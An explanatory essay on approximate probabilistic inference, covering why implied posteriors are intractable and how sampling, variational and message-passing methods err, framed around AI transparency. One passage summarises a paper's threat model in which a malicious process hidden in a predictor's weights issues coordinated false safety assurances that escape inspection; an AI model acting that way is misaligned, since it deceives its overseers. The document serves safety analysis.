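# Approximate inference and inaccessible beliefs: what an agent acts on when the beliefs its model implies are never computed

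## Implied beliefs, computed beliefs and the worry about transparency

Approximate inference replaces an exact probability calculation with a faster one that is meant to give nearly the same answer. Statisticians, engineers and AI researchers rely on it because the exact calculation would often take too long for any computer to finish. A system that uses it starts from a description of how the world might be, takes in evidence, runs the faster calculation and acts on the result. The description and the evidence together determine what the system ought to believe, but the system never computes that belief, and usually nobody else does either. Someone who reads the description carefully may therefore still be unable to tell what the system will do.

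How much this matters depends on the description, the shortcut and the final decision. A case small enough to need no shortcut is a useful place to start.

### A case small enough to work out

Suppose that 1% of a population has a medical condition. A test for it is positive for 90% of people who have the condition (the hit rate) and 5% of those who do not (the false-alarm rate). These three percentages make up a *model*, which is a probability distribution over quantities people can observe, here the test result, and quantities they cannot, here the condition. The model's structure is that the result depends on the condition, and its parameters are the three percentages. The *evidence* is what someone has observed. The *posterior* is the model's distribution over the unobserved quantities given the evidence.

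Say the test comes out positive. Out of 10,000 people, 100 have the condition and 90 of them test positive. Of the 9,900 who do not have it, 495 test positive as well. That makes 585 positive results, and 90 of those 585 people are ill, which is 15.4%. In symbols:

P(ill | positive) = (0.01 × 0.90) / (0.01 × 0.90 + 0.99 × 0.05) = 0.009 / 0.0585 ≈ 0.154

The denominator, 5.85%, is the probability that a person drawn at random tests positive, whether or not they are ill. It comes from a *marginal*, the probability distribution of one or a few variables with all the others summed out. Here the sum has two terms. In larger problems, most of the computation goes into sums of the same kind with vastly more terms.

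The figure of 15.4% follows from the three percentages, although it appears nowhere in the model. It is the *implied belief*, the probability that follows exactly from the model and the evidence, whether or not anything computes it. The *computed belief* is what a system's own inference algorithm produces, which may be a probability, a sample or some other summary. A doctor who accepts all three percentages but announces that the patient is 90% likely to be ill has a computed belief of 90% and an implied belief of 15.4%.

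Confusing implied beliefs with computed ones is an old mistake that is easy to make about chess. *Belief and Incompleteness*, a paper from the research institute SRI, describes an agent who knows that chess is a finite game and reasons that the rules are enough, in principle, to work out whether White can force a win. When he learns that a second agent knows the rules, he concludes that the second agent must know the answer. The second agent reasons the same way about himself and agrees, though he could never carry out the computation. Both assume that an agent knows all the consequences of what he believes.

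Psychology has a version of the same gap. Many cognitive scientists model perception and reasoning as Bayesian inference, the calculation of posteriors. *Can Bayesian Models of Cognition Show That We Are Epistemically Rational?* (2023) argues that the success of these models does not establish that people are rational in the Bayesian sense. Most modellers posit algorithms that only approximate the full calculation, and even a very successful model of that kind would not prove that the result is rational.

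### Why people hoped to read beliefs off a network

Anyone who has to trust a machine has a practical reason to want to know its beliefs. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* argues that if a system behaves as though it had a certain belief or goal, we can make reasonable predictions about what it will do in untested situations. The paper assumes that a model of the world guides the system's behaviour, and derives bounds on what an observer can predict about new situations. Because observing behaviour has these limits, examining the system's internals is an attractive alternative, and one kind of model long seemed well suited to it.

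A *Bayesian network* is a compact way to write down a model with many variables. It is a diagram in which each variable is a node and arrows run from some nodes to others, without ever forming a cycle. The nodes with arrows into a given node are its parents. Each node carries a small table, which lists how probable its values are for every combination of its parents' values. To get the probability of a complete state of affairs, one looks up the matching entry in every table and multiplies:

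P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁ | parents of x₁) × … × P(xₙ | parents of xₙ)

The medical case is a network with two nodes and one arrow, from the condition to the test result. A larger model with 200 yes-or-no variables has 2²⁰⁰ complete states, about 1.6 × 10⁶⁰, and a plain list of their probabilities would need nearly as many numbers. If the model is written as a network in which no node has more than three parents, its tables need at most 200 × 8 = 1,600 numbers. A person with patience can read that many, particularly when each concerns one variable and its immediate causes.

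In *The ethics of artificial intelligence*, Bostrom and Yudkowsky (2014) imagined a bank that uses a machine-learning algorithm to recommend mortgage applications for approval. A rejected applicant sues for racial discrimination. The bank replies that discrimination is impossible because the algorithm isn't given applicants' race. Yet the approval rate for black applicants keeps falling, and ten test applications with equal qualifications get different results by race. If the algorithm is a complicated neural network, they wrote, it may be nearly impossible to find out why. If it uses decision trees or Bayesian networks, it is "much more transparent to programmer inspection", and an auditor might discover that it relies on the addresses of people who were born or used to live in poor areas.

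Luke Muehlhauser quoted this passage in August 2013, before the chapter was published, in *Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems*, a post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on AI safety. He presented it as part of a common view that he wanted people to question. He weakens it himself in a footnote, where he says that a Bayesian network with hundreds of nodes that match no human concept may be no clearer than a large neural network.

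Even a small model calls for caution, because its implications can be hard to see. The table in the medical network gives 90% as the probability that someone who is ill tests positive. A patient who tests positive wants to know the probability of being ill, which is 15.4% and appears in no table. Most people need pencil and paper to work it out, even from only three numbers. Steinhardt (2014), in *A Fervent Defense of Frequentist Statistics*, made a related complaint about Bayesian statistics in general. Its defenders often say that it makes assumptions explicit because it requires a written prior, the distribution one starts from before seeing data. Steinhardt answered that it can be very hard to understand how a prior behaves, so an assumption may be explicit while its content stays obscure.

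### Asking a network what it believes

The first open question at the end of Muehlhauser's post is about scale. He thought a logical system with 200 rules might be more transparent than a Bayesian network with 200 nodes, but asked whether the same would be true of 100,000 rules and 100,000 nodes. He wrote that one can at least query the network to ask "what it believes about X", which is not necessarily possible with the logical system.

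If this held, an inspector could enter the evidence, ask about the variable that matters, and get the belief without reading 100,000 tables.

But computing the answer can be hard. The direct method for finding the probability of X given the evidence is to add up the probabilities of all complete states in which the evidence holds and X is true, then divide by the total for all states in which the evidence holds. In a network of 200 yes-or-no nodes with ten observed, the second sum has 2¹⁹⁰ terms, or about 1.6 × 10⁵⁷. For 100,000 nodes, the number of complete states is some 30,000 digits long. Much better methods exist, and they make the query easy on some networks, but no known method does so on all of them. So Muehlhauser's remark holds as it stands where an exact answer is feasible to compute, which is generally not the case for the 100,000-node networks he had in mind.

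An inspector with such a network would have to run an approximate algorithm, and her choice of algorithm would affect what she learns. If she uses the same algorithm and settings as the system, she learns something about what the system computes, which helps her predict it, but not what the model implies. If she uses a slower and more careful algorithm, her answer may be closer to the implied belief and may therefore differ from the number the system acts on. "What it believes" can refer to either quantity, and the two are sure to match only when inference is exact.

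Muehlhauser opened a discussion of the post on the forum LessWrong, under the title *Transparency in safety-critical systems*, and nobody there mentioned how much computation inference takes. One commenter found another hidden assumption in the remark about queries, namely that some node corresponds exactly to what we mean by "X", that we know which node it is, and that we know how we know. The commenter argued that with logical rules one can at least have a formal proof that a term in the system's language is equivalent to "X" in some model, and then ask what the rules prove about it. Somebody replied that a Bayesian network can answer many queries that match no single node, most famously those of the form P(A | B).

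The reply is true but helps only a little. Combining nodes lets an inspector ask more questions, but A and B still have to mean something to the inspector. This problem of meaning is separate from the problem of computation. Even if exact inference required no computation, an inspector could query the wrong node and get an exact answer. In the medical case, the labels are not in dispute, yet the implied belief and the computed belief can still differ.

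### Three claims to test

The worry about approximate inference and transparency is a chain of claims, and someone could accept the first claims and reject the last.

1. For models of realistic size, the implied beliefs are usually out of reach, both for the system and for the people who inspect it.
2. A system's behaviour depends on its model and its inference algorithm together, so two systems with the same model can act differently on the same evidence.
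3. Reading the model alone can therefore mislead a person about what the system will do.

People who build such systems agree that implied beliefs usually can't be computed in practice. Stefano Ermon, a computer scientist at Stanford, wrote in a project summary for the Future of Life Institute, which recommended a grant for his work, that exact techniques are accurate but do not scale, while approximate ones scale better but in most cases have no formal guarantee of accuracy. He was writing about machines such as self-driving cars, which must estimate the probability that a pedestrian will cross.

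Theorems about ideal agents often have conditions that raise the same difficulty. *Model-based Policy Optimization under Approximate Bayesian Inference* discusses an agent that keeps a posterior over possible models of its environment, draws one model from it, works out the best policy for that model, and follows that policy to gather more data. Earlier theorists proved that such an agent's regret (its total shortfall against the best policy, averaged over the prior) grows only about as fast as the square root of the number of episodes. The proof needs the exact posterior, a condition the paper calls unlikely to hold in practice. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024) derives an upper bound on the probability that an action does harm, but estimating that bound also requires enough computing power to approximate the posterior over theories.

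Even in the medical case, behaviour depends on the algorithm. Suppose a machine must order a scan whenever the probability of illness is above 10%. Instead of calculating that probability exactly, it simulates 100 patients from the model, discards those who test negative, and takes the share of ill people among the rest as its belief. On average, only about six patients remain. The chance that a simulated patient is both ill and positive is 0.9%, so about 40% of runs (0.991¹⁰⁰) contain no such patient. An auditor who knows the model and the 10% rule, and calculates the probability correctly, will predict a scan every time, but the machine will fail to order one in somewhat more than 40% of runs.

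Ermon (2017), in *Robust probabilistic inference engines for autonomous agents*, distinguished what to compute, which the model specifies, from how to compute it, which depends on the algorithm. He held that safety requires both precise models and accurate reasoning techniques. A committed Bayesian can accept this distinction. In the comments on Steinhardt's essay, Yudkowsky insisted that Bayesianism is a background theory of knowledge and was never meant as a toolbox of algorithms, so programmers can solve the problem it sets by whatever means work. On that view, the posterior is a standard for judging an algorithm's output but doesn't determine what the output will be. Steinhardt had rarely seen computational limits overcome simply by approximating Bayes.

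This does not necessarily mislead the reader, because an error in a belief need not change an action. The machine would have ordered the scan whether it computed 13% or 18%. More computation also reduces the error. With 100,000 simulated patients, about 5,850 remain, the typical error falls to roughly half a percentage point, and the auditor's prediction becomes safe. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) builds on a similar hope. It proposes an AI with two parts: a world model that generates theories to explain the data, and an inference machine, itself a neural network, that estimates the probability of an answer to a question. The world model implies one correct probability for each query, which the network only approximates. The paper considers it a crucial safety property that more computing power reliably improves the approximation.

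Most neural networks do not separate a world model from the inference procedure that uses it. *Semantic Communication meets System 2 ML* (2025), which also proposes keeping the two apart, observes that ordinary deep learning often merges knowledge and inference in one model. Someone inspecting such a network has no separate list of assumptions to read.

When a design separates implied beliefs from computed ones, the difference between them could be dangerous. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) writes P_n for the implied posterior and Q for the trained system that approximates it, and considers the possibility that the best explanation of the data involves a malicious agent. If P_n itself favoured such an explanation, the paper argues, people could detect this by querying Q's explanations, and an honest posterior would also give that agent's harms a high probability,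 which favours withholding deployment. The remaining danger is a malicious process hidden in the network's weights that produces plausible explanations and then, at run time, coordinated false assurances of safety. Such a process would make Q differ from P_n, so studying P_n could not reveal it. The paper proposes averaging over many samples, leaving a safety margin proportional to the approximation error, and abstaining when uncertainty is large. The margin is only as reliable as the estimate of the error, and measuring the error directly would require computing the posterior, which nobody can do.

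## Why the beliefs a model implies usually cannot be computed

Working out an implied belief takes only multiplication and addition, but it can require too many steps to be practical. Computing a marginal by directly summing the probabilities of complete states takes 2ⁿ terms for n yes-or-no variables, so each new variable doubles the work.

Some models need a sum of this size before they yield any probabilities at all. Take a black-and-white image of 10 by 10 pixels in which neighbouring pixels tend to match. A modeller can describe it with an *undirected graphical model*, a diagram with plain lines instead of arrows. Each pair of neighbouring pixels gets a small table of scores, high if the two match and low if they differ. Multiplying all the scores for one particular image gives that image a weight. The weights do not add up to 1, so the modeller has to divide by their total:

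p(x) = weight(x) / Z, where Z is the sum of the weights of all possible images

Z is called the *normalizing constant*. With 100 pixels there are 2¹⁰⁰ images, about 1.27 × 10³⁰, and a computer that added a billion weights a second would take about 40 trillion years to add them all.

The probability that a given pixel is black is the same sum, taken only over images where that pixel is black, divided by Z. A fast way to compute normalizing constants would therefore also be a fast way to compute marginals, and Chandrasekaran, Srebro and Harsha note in *Complexity of Inference in Graphical Models* that the converse also holds. Wainwright (2006) notes in *Estimating the “Wrong” Graphical Model* that the derivatives of log Z with respect to the model's parameters are the marginals. A Bayesian network needs no Z before there is evidence, because its tables already multiply to proper probabilities.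 Once evidence arrives, the probability of that evidence (5.85% in the medical case) becomes the normalizing constant.

### Adding up in a better order

Forty trillion years is the price of a bad method. Consider four yes-or-no variables in a chain, A → B → C → D, and suppose someone wants the marginal of D. The table for D doesn't mention A, so it can stay outside the sum over A. Moving every table as far out as it will go gives

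P(d) = Σ_c P(d | c) Σ_b P(c | b) Σ_a P(b | a) P(a)

The innermost sum removes A and leaves two numbers, one for each value of B. The next sum removes B and leaves two numbers, one for each value of C. Each step takes four multiplications, so a chain of 100 variables needs about 400, while the direct method adds up 2¹⁰⁰ terms.

*Variable elimination* removes variables one at a time. To remove a variable, it multiplies together all the tables that include it, sums it out, and puts the resulting table back among the others. The new table covers every variable that shared a table with the removed one. That is a single neighbour on a chain but can be many variables on a tangled graph, and a table over k yes-or-no variables has 2ᵏ entries.

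We can remove the pixels of the 10 by 10 image one at a time, left to right and row by row. Each removal leaves a table over the ten pixels along the edge of what remains. Counting the pixel being removed, the largest table has eleven variables and 2,048 entries. For 100 pixels that comes to about 200,000 entries, which a laptop can process in a fraction of a second. A 100 by 100 grid, still a very small picture, needs tables of 2¹⁰¹ entries, or about 2.5 × 10³⁰, and no other order of removal avoids tables of that size.

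The *treewidth* of a graph is the largest number of neighbours any variable has when it is removed, if the variables are removed in the order that keeps this number smallest. A tree has treewidth 1, and an n by n grid has treewidth n. To find the treewidth of a Bayesian network, one first draws a line between any two parents of the same child, because the child's probability table includes both, and then drops the arrowheads. In *The Necessity of Bounded Treewidth for Efficient Inference in Bayesian Networks*, Kwisthout, Bodlaender and van der Gaag describe the running time of the standard exact method as exponential only in the treewidth and linear in the size of the network. Exact inference is therefore feasible on a network of 100,000 nodes if its treewidth is 10.

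Exact inference is also easy in two other families of models, because their posteriors have simple formulas. In a *conjugate* model, the posterior has the same mathematical form as the prior. If a statistician describes her uncertainty about a coin's bias with a Beta distribution with parameters a and b, then after h heads and t tails the posterior is a Beta distribution with parameters a + h and b + t, so she can update with two additions instead of an integral. In a *linear-Gaussian* model, each variable is a weighted sum of its parents plus normally distributed noise. The posterior is then also normal, and computing it with standard linear algebra takes time that grows roughly with the cube of the number of variables. This convenience is easily lost, because adding k hidden yes-or-no switches that change the noise levels can turn the posterior into a mixture of 2ᵏ normal distributions.

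### What the theorems establish

In 1990, Gregory Cooper gave the first strong reason to doubt that a cleverer method could succeed where variable elimination fails on large grids. He proved that exact inference in Bayesian networks is *NP-hard*, meaning that a fast algorithm for it would yield a fast algorithm for every yes-or-no problem whose solutions are quick to check. A problem is *#P-hard* if a fast algorithm for it would yield a fast way to count the solutions of every such yes-or-no problem. An algorithm is fast in this sense if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size. Most computer scientists believe that no fast algorithm exists for NP-hard or #P-hard problems, although nobody has proved it.

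Kwisthout, in *The Parameterized Complexity of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Networks*, gives a construction that makes the connection visible. Start from a logical formula, say "not (x₁ or x₂), and not x₃". Make each xᵢ a node without parents that is true with probability ½. Make each "or", "and" and "not" a node whose table copies the rule for that word, so that the last node, V, is true exactly when the whole formula is. Then

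P(V = true) = (number of ways to make the formula true) / 2ⁿ

Here only one of the eight combinations works (all three false), so the probability is 1/8. With 300 variables, there are too many combinations to check. Deciding whether P(V = true) is above zero means deciding whether the formula has a solution, which is NP-hard. Computing the probability exactly means counting the solutions, so Chavez and Cooper (1990), in *A randomized approximation algorithm for probabilistic inference on Bayesian belief networks*, describe inference as hard for #P, a stronger claim than NP-hardness.

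*On the Hardness of Approximate Reasoning* (Roth, 1993) showed that counting a formula's solutions can be intractable even when finding one is trivial. A monotone formula contains no "not", so setting every variable to true always satisfies it, but counting all its solutions is still intractable. For most of the restricted kinds of formula that Roth studied, even an approximate count is intractable.

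According to Kwisthout, Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved in 1993 that no fast algorithm can guarantee an approximation of posterior probabilities to within a fixed error below ½ on every network, unless every problem whose solutions can be checked quickly can also be solved quickly. Ignoring the network and always answering 50% already guarantees an error of at most ½.

The formula network shows why. If an algorithm always came within 0.49 of the right answer, we could use it to find a solution to any formula that has one. We enter the evidence that V is true and ask for the probability that x₁ is true. If x₁ is true in every solution, the right answer is 1 and the algorithm must return more than 0.5. If x₁ is false in every solution, it must return less than 0.5. If x₁ is true in some solutions and false in others, either value will do. We then fix x₁ at the value the algorithm favours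 and repeat the process for each remaining variable. After n queries every variable has a value, and we can quickly check whether those values satisfy the formula.

*Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks* (Huggins, 2013) explains that randomized algorithms, which only have to be right with high probability, face nearly the same barrier, under an assumption that complexity theorists find about as believable.

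Dagum and Luby's proof needs only one observed variable and at most three parents per node. The 200-node network had the same limit on parents, which kept its tables short enough for a patient person to read. A limit that makes a model readable therefore does not by itself make its implied beliefs computable.

This result depends on there being evidence. Without any, a programmer can simulate complete states from the top of the network downwards and count how often the variable comes out true. With ten thousand simulations, the estimate is within one percentage point of the correct probability about 95% of the time, however large the network is. With evidence, the programmer must discard every simulation that contradicts it. In the medical case, about 6% remained. If the evidence is that V is true, and V is true in only one of 2³⁰⁰ combinations, in practice none will remain.

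Even without evidence, the guarantee covers only absolute error. An estimate accurate to within one percentage point cannot distinguish an accident probability of one in a thousand from one in a million. Guaranteeing an answer within a fixed factor of the true probability is NP-hard even without evidence, because such an answer would reveal whether P(V = true) is zero.

### Whether approximation is a cure

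When critics object that Bayesian models of the mind require intractable calculations, a common answer is that the brain only approximates them. Kwisthout, Wareham and van Rooij disputed that answer in a 2011 letter to the editor, *Bayesian Intractability is not an Ailment that Approximation Can Cure*. They agreed that minds probably use all kinds of quick and inexact algorithms, but argued that calling an algorithm approximate does not make the task feasible, because the approximate versions are in general intractable too.

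Their example is the *most probable explanation*, the assignment of true or false to all the hypotheses that has the highest probability given the observations. It is NP-hard to find this assignment, to find one whose probability is close to the highest, or to find one whose probability reaches any fixed threshold between 0 and 1. These results don't concern marginals directly, but the 1993 theorem supports the same argument for marginals.

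Kwisthout and colleagues argue that when an approximate algorithm runs quickly and gives good answers, it does so only on inputs for which the task is tractable, while the model as written covers all inputs. They want modellers to state this restriction openly, for instance by assuming that the network has low treewidth.

The natural defence is that real problems have structure which the worst cases lack. People's beliefs about pedestrians, for example, don't encode a logic puzzle with 300 variables. The critics don't really dispute this, but they ask for details. In *Bridging the gap between theory and practice of approximate Bayesian inference*, Kwisthout and van Rooij say that anyone who claims approximation makes a model tractable must define the approximation, name the features of the input that are supposed to be small in real life, prove that the task becomes feasible when they are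 small, and give evidence that they are.

A definition is needed because an approximate explanation can be one that is almost as probable as the best, one that resembles the best, or one that is likely to be the best. An explanation can meet one of these definitions without meeting the others. For example, two diagnoses may have probabilities of 41% and 40% and call for opposite treatments. An algorithm that returns the second is off by only one percentage point in probability, but its answer leads to the opposite treatment.

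Kwisthout and van Rooij then try to meet their own demands on the task of finding the explanation that is best under most settings of the intermediate variables, which are neither observed nor part of the explanation. Their algorithm draws some settings at random, finds the best explanation for each, and takes a majority vote. They argue that this is fast if treewidth is low, variables have few values, and the best explanation rarely changes from one setting to another. They offer much less evidence that human beliefs meet these conditions. They argue for low treewidth by analogy with machine learning, where limiting treewidth keeps a model from fitting noise, and they know of no empirical study confirming that the best explanation rarely changes.

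Dagum and Luby, who had proved the hardness theorem, gave a better-supported reply in *An Optimal Approximation Algorithm for Bayesian-Inference* (1997). They point out that the hardness result holds for networks that may contain conditional probabilities arbitrarily close to 0, and the formula network is full of zeros and ones. We can measure how extreme a variable's table is by dividing the highest probability of one of its values, over all settings of the parents, by the lowest. The medical test is positive with probability 90% or 5%, a ratio of 18. Huggins explains that if the largest such ratio in the network is moderate, a fast randomized algorithm can approximate posteriors to within a chosen factor. He concludes that determinism is what makes approximation hard. Kwisthout adds the condition that the number of observed variables must be small, which is a problem for a machine with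 a thousand sensor readings.

Kwisthout collected results of this kind using *parameterized complexity*, the study of which features of an input have to stay small for a hard problem to become feasible. Approximation does extend what is feasible, but only under particular conditions:

| What the network is known to have | Exact posterior | Posterior within a fixed absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| Low treewidth, few values per variable | feasible | feasible |
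| Few parents per node, few observed variables | hard | hard |
| Evidence that is not too improbable | hard | feasible |
| No extreme probabilities, few observed variables | hard | feasible |

The last two rows count against a strong reading of the letter's title, because in them approximation makes an otherwise infeasible task feasible without low treewidth.

Chandrasekaran and colleagues asked whether any property of the graph alone, other than low treewidth, could make exact inference easy whatever numbers the tables contain. For yes-or-no variables they found none, given standard assumptions and a conjecture in graph theory that was open at the time. Kwisthout, Bodlaender and van der Gaag reached a similar conclusion for Bayesian networks from a different assumption, though they allowed that particular classes of network might have features an algorithm could exploit. In *Parameterized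 Completeness Results for Bayesian Inference*, Bodlaender, Donselaar and Kwisthout (2022) give reasons, again resting on a conjecture, to think that any deterministic algorithm needs memory that grows exponentially with treewidth.

### How much a worst case settles

All of these theorems concern procedures that must work on every network of some kind. Kwisthout and de Campos (2015) say in *Computational Complexity of Bayesian Networks* that NP-hardness means "no more, no less" than that there is no hope of a fast algorithm for all instances. A particular network may still be easy, and so may some questions about a hard network. For example, if a node and all its descendants are neither observed nor part of the question, their tables sum to 1, so an algorithm can delete them without changing the answer. A question about a few early causes in a network of 100,000 nodes may therefore depend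 on only a few dozen nodes.

The theorems therefore support the claim that no fast procedure gives every system access to all the beliefs its model implies, though a particular system may still have access to its own. Whether implied beliefs usually cannot be computed depends on the models people build. For models like the 100 by 100 grid, exact marginals cannot be computed in practice unless the tables have some special form.

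The theorems also concern guarantees of accuracy. An algorithm may be right to three decimal places on some network even though nobody can certify that it is. Suppose a fast procedure computed, with each posterior, an always-valid upper bound on its error. On some networks that bound would have to be ½ or more, because otherwise the procedure would be an algorithm that the 1993 theorem rules out. The safety margin in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* depends on an error estimate, and no fast method can supply one that is both useful and guaranteed to be valid in every case.

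An inspector can find out in advance whether variable elimination will work. She chooses an order for removing the variables and calculates how large each table would be, without filling any in. If the largest table covers 26 yes-or-no variables, it has about 67 million entries, and an ordinary computer can calculate the implied belief exactly. If every order she tries leads to a table covering a hundred variables, she will need another method, probably an approximate one.

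## What sampling, variational methods and message passing return instead

An inspector who cannot eliminate the variables one at a time can use three main families of approximate method. *Sampling* gives her a list of possible states in which more probable states appear more often. *Variational inference* gives her a simpler distribution to use in place of the posterior. *Belief propagation* gives her a small table of probabilities for each variable and each linked pair. All three start from the same model and evidence and avoid computing the normalizing constant, but they make different kinds of errors.

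### Sampling

Physicists at Los Alamos published the basic method, the Metropolis algorithm, in 1953. It wanders from state to state as follows.

1. Start at any state x that agrees with the evidence.
2. Propose a nearby state x′, using a rule that is as likely to propose x′ from x as x from x′.
3. Move to x′ with probability min(1, weight(x′) / weight(x)).
4. If the move fails, stay at x and record x again. Then go back to step 2.

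The rule uses only a ratio of weights, so Z cancels. *Bayesian Neural Networks* (2021) gives this as the reason such methods suit posteriors, which are usually easy to compute except for the normalizing constant. In the pixel image, a proposal that flips one pixel changes only the scores for that pixel and its neighbours, at most four, so a step takes the same amount of computation on a 100 by 100 grid as on a 10 by 10 one.

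To see why the proportions come out right, suppose state A has posterior probability 0.6 and state B has 0.2. The algorithm accepts every proposed move from B to A, but only one in three from A to B. If it spends 60% of its time at A and 20% at B, moves from A to B happen at a rate proportional to 0.6 × 1/3 = 0.2, and moves from B to A at a rate proportional to 0.2 × 1 = 0.2. These rates are equal, so the proportions don't change. If the proposals can eventually reach every state, the list will settle into these proportions given enough time, wherever it began.

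The inspector estimates the probability of X by the share of recorded states in which X is true. Her estimate has some random error because the number of states is finite, and the error is larger because neighbouring states resemble each other. If the correlation between states is 0.9 one step apart, 0.81 two steps apart, and so on, 19,000 states carry about as much information as 1,000 independent ones. She can estimate the size of this kind of error and reduce it by running more steps.

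A posterior with separate peaks causes more trouble. Suppose the unknown is a single number, and the posterior has a bell-shaped peak around 0 that holds 70% of the probability and another around 20 that holds 30%, each with a standard deviation of 1. The implied belief that the number exceeds 10 is then 30%. A chain (the usual name for such a walk) that moves at most one unit at a time has to land within half a unit of 10 to get across. In the long run it lands there about once in 10²¹ steps, or once in roughly 30,000 years at a billion steps a second. In practice, a chain that starts near 0 gives a computed belief of 0%, and one that starts near 20 gives 100%. The mistake doesn't show up in the estimated random error, which is zero because every entry falls on the same side of 10.

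The usual precaution is to run several chains from different starting points and compare them. A statistic called R̂ ("R-hat") compares the variance of all the entries pooled together with the average variance inside each chain. It is close to 1 when the chains agree and large when they sit in different peaks. But if each of four chains is equally likely to end up in either of two peaks, all four end up in the same one an eighth of the time, and R̂ then stays close to 1 even though the chains have missed a peak. A large R̂ also doesn't show how much probability each peak holds. If two chains settle in each peak, pooling them gives each peak 50% because of where the chains started, whatever the peaks' actual probabilities are.

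### Variational inference

Variational inference turns the problem into a search. The programmer chooses a family of simple distributions, and the algorithm looks for the member q that is closest to the posterior p. The usual measure of distance is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, the average of log(q/p) over states drawn from q, which is zero only when the two distributions are the same. It contains the unknown Z, but in a convenient way:

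log Z = (average over q of log weight − log q) + divergence from q to p

The left side is the same for every q, so raising the term in brackets lowers the divergence by the same amount. The algorithm can compute that term without Z. When it can't raise the term any further, it returns q, a formula from which the inspector can read off probabilities. She does not learn how close q is to p, because the remaining divergence is log Z minus that term, and she doesn't know log Z.

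*Variational Inference* (2016), a review for statisticians, concentrates on the *mean-field* family, in which all the unobserved variables are independent of one another. This makes the search manageable, and the cost is visible in a case with only two variables. Let x and y have a normal posterior with means of 0, variances of 1 and a correlation of 0.9. Apart from a constant,

log p(x, y) = −(x² − 1.8xy + y²) / (2 × 0.19), where 0.19 = 1 − 0.9²

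The approximation must have the form q₁(x) × q₂(y). With q₂ held fixed, the best q₁ is proportional to the exponential of log p(x, y) averaged over q₂. Averaging replaces y in the middle term with its mean under q₂, written m₂, and turns y² into a constant:

log q₁(x) = −(x² − 1.8 m₂x) / (2 × 0.19) + constant

This is a normal distribution with mean 0.9m₂ and variance 0.19. By symmetry, q₂ has mean 0.9m₁ and variance 0.19. The two equations for the means agree only if both means are 0, which is correct. The variances should be 1, but the algorithm returns 0.19, which is the variance of x given the exact value of y. The resulting 95% interval for x runs from −0.85 to 0.85 instead of −1.96 to 1.96, and contains x only 61% of the time. *Pen and Paper Exercises in Machine Learning* (2022) works through a similar case and points out that the normal form of q₁ and q₂ follows from the model, so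 it doesn't have to be assumed.

Margossian and Saul (2023), in *The Shrinkage-Delinkage Trade-off*, proved that when a mean-field normal distribution approximates a normal posterior, it never overstates the variance of any variable and understates at least one if any variables are correlated. If many variables all have correlation 0.9 with one another, each computed variance falls towards a tenth of its true value as their number grows, even though the error per variable in the entropy, a measure of overall spread, shrinks to zero. *Variational Inference for Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) proves that a factorized approximation with the correct variances must overstate the entropy if the variables are correlated, so choosing the independent factors by another measure of distance does not avoid the problem.

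Whether mean-field inference is overconfident depends on the question, although for decades textbooks and reviews described it as overconfident in general. In the two-variable case, the sum x + y has an implied variance of 3.8 but a computed variance of 0.38, so the approximation greatly understates the uncertainty. The difference x − y has an implied variance of only 0.2 and the same computed variance of 0.38, so the approximation overstates the uncertainty.

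Odgers, Riegler and colleagues (2026), in *Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance*, showed that the second kind of error matters a good deal in linear regression. Mean-field inference tends to overstate the variance of the parameter combinations that the training data pin down most tightly, which are also the ones that matter for inputs like the training data. On average over the training inputs, its predictions are therefore at least as uncertain as the exact posterior's. This theorem assumes that the noise level is known and that the prior treats all parameters alike. They also found that the ratio of computed to implied variance averages exactly 1 over the posterior's principal directions. In the example, these directions are the sum and the difference, with ratios of 0.1 and 1.9. In an extreme case with very many parameters, the data do not reduce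 the computed uncertainty about familiar inputs at all.

A single normal distribution approximates a posterior with two peaks badly. Fitting it to the 70% peak gives a divergence of log(1/0.7), or about 0.36, and fitting it to the 30% peak gives about 1.20. One broad curve over both would give a much larger divergence, because it would put probability in the empty region between them. The algorithm therefore settles on one peak, sometimes the smaller, and the computed belief that the number exceeds 10 is practically 0% or 100%. A Metropolis chain would eventually correct this, but more computing time would not improve the variational answer unless the programmer also chose a richer family of distributions.

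### Belief propagation

Belief propagation aims at the marginals directly. It applies to models made of scores for single variables and for linked pairs, such as the pixel image, with the evidence entering through the single-variable scores. The algorithm repeatedly updates a *message* along each link in each direction. A message from t to s is a short list with one number for each value of s:

message from t to s, at value x_s = Σ over x_t of [score(x_t) × score(x_s, x_t) × product of the messages into t from all its neighbours except s]

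When the messages stop changing, the computed belief about s is the score for s times all the incoming messages, rescaled to add up to 1. On the chain from A to D, the message from A to B is the table left after summing out A. The algorithm therefore does the same calculation as variable elimination and gives exact marginals, as it does on any tree. It never builds a table for more than two variables, so one round of updates is quick even on a 100 by 100 grid, which has only 19,800 links but is far too large for exact elimination.

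But grids have loops, and on a loop the algorithm counts evidence more than once. Suppose A, B and C are yes-or-no variables linked in a triangle, and each pair scores 9 if the two match and 1 if they differ. The only evidence favours "yes" for A by 3 to 1, so the model implies a 75% probability that A is "yes". Belief propagation sends A's evidence round the triangle in both directions and treats it as independent support when it returns to A. Once the messages settle, each direction multiplies the odds of "yes" by about 2.2, which raises the computed probability to 94%.

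Beliefs about pairs can be wrong even when the beliefs about single variables are right. Suppose somebody claims that A, B and C are each "yes" with probability 50%, and that every pair is certain to differ. Each pair's table then gives ½ to (yes, no), ½ to (no, yes) and 0 to the rest. Each row and column adds up to 50%, so the table agrees with those for the single variables. But if A differs from B and B differs from C, A and C must be the same, because there are only two values, so no joint distribution has these marginals. Wainwright calls tables that pass such local checks *pseudomarginals*, and notes that on any graph with loops some of them belong to no joint distribution.

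Belief propagation can produce almost exactly this set of beliefs. In one example, each pair in the triangle scores 1 if its two variables differ and 0.01 if they match, and there is no evidence about any variable. Messages that favour neither value already satisfy the update rule, so the algorithm stops there. It correctly gives each variable a 50% probability of taking either value, but it gives each pair a 99% probability of differing. The correct figure is 67%, because nearly all the probability lies on the six states in which one variable differs from the other two, and any given pair differs in four of those states. An inspector who checked only the single-variable probabilities would miss this error.

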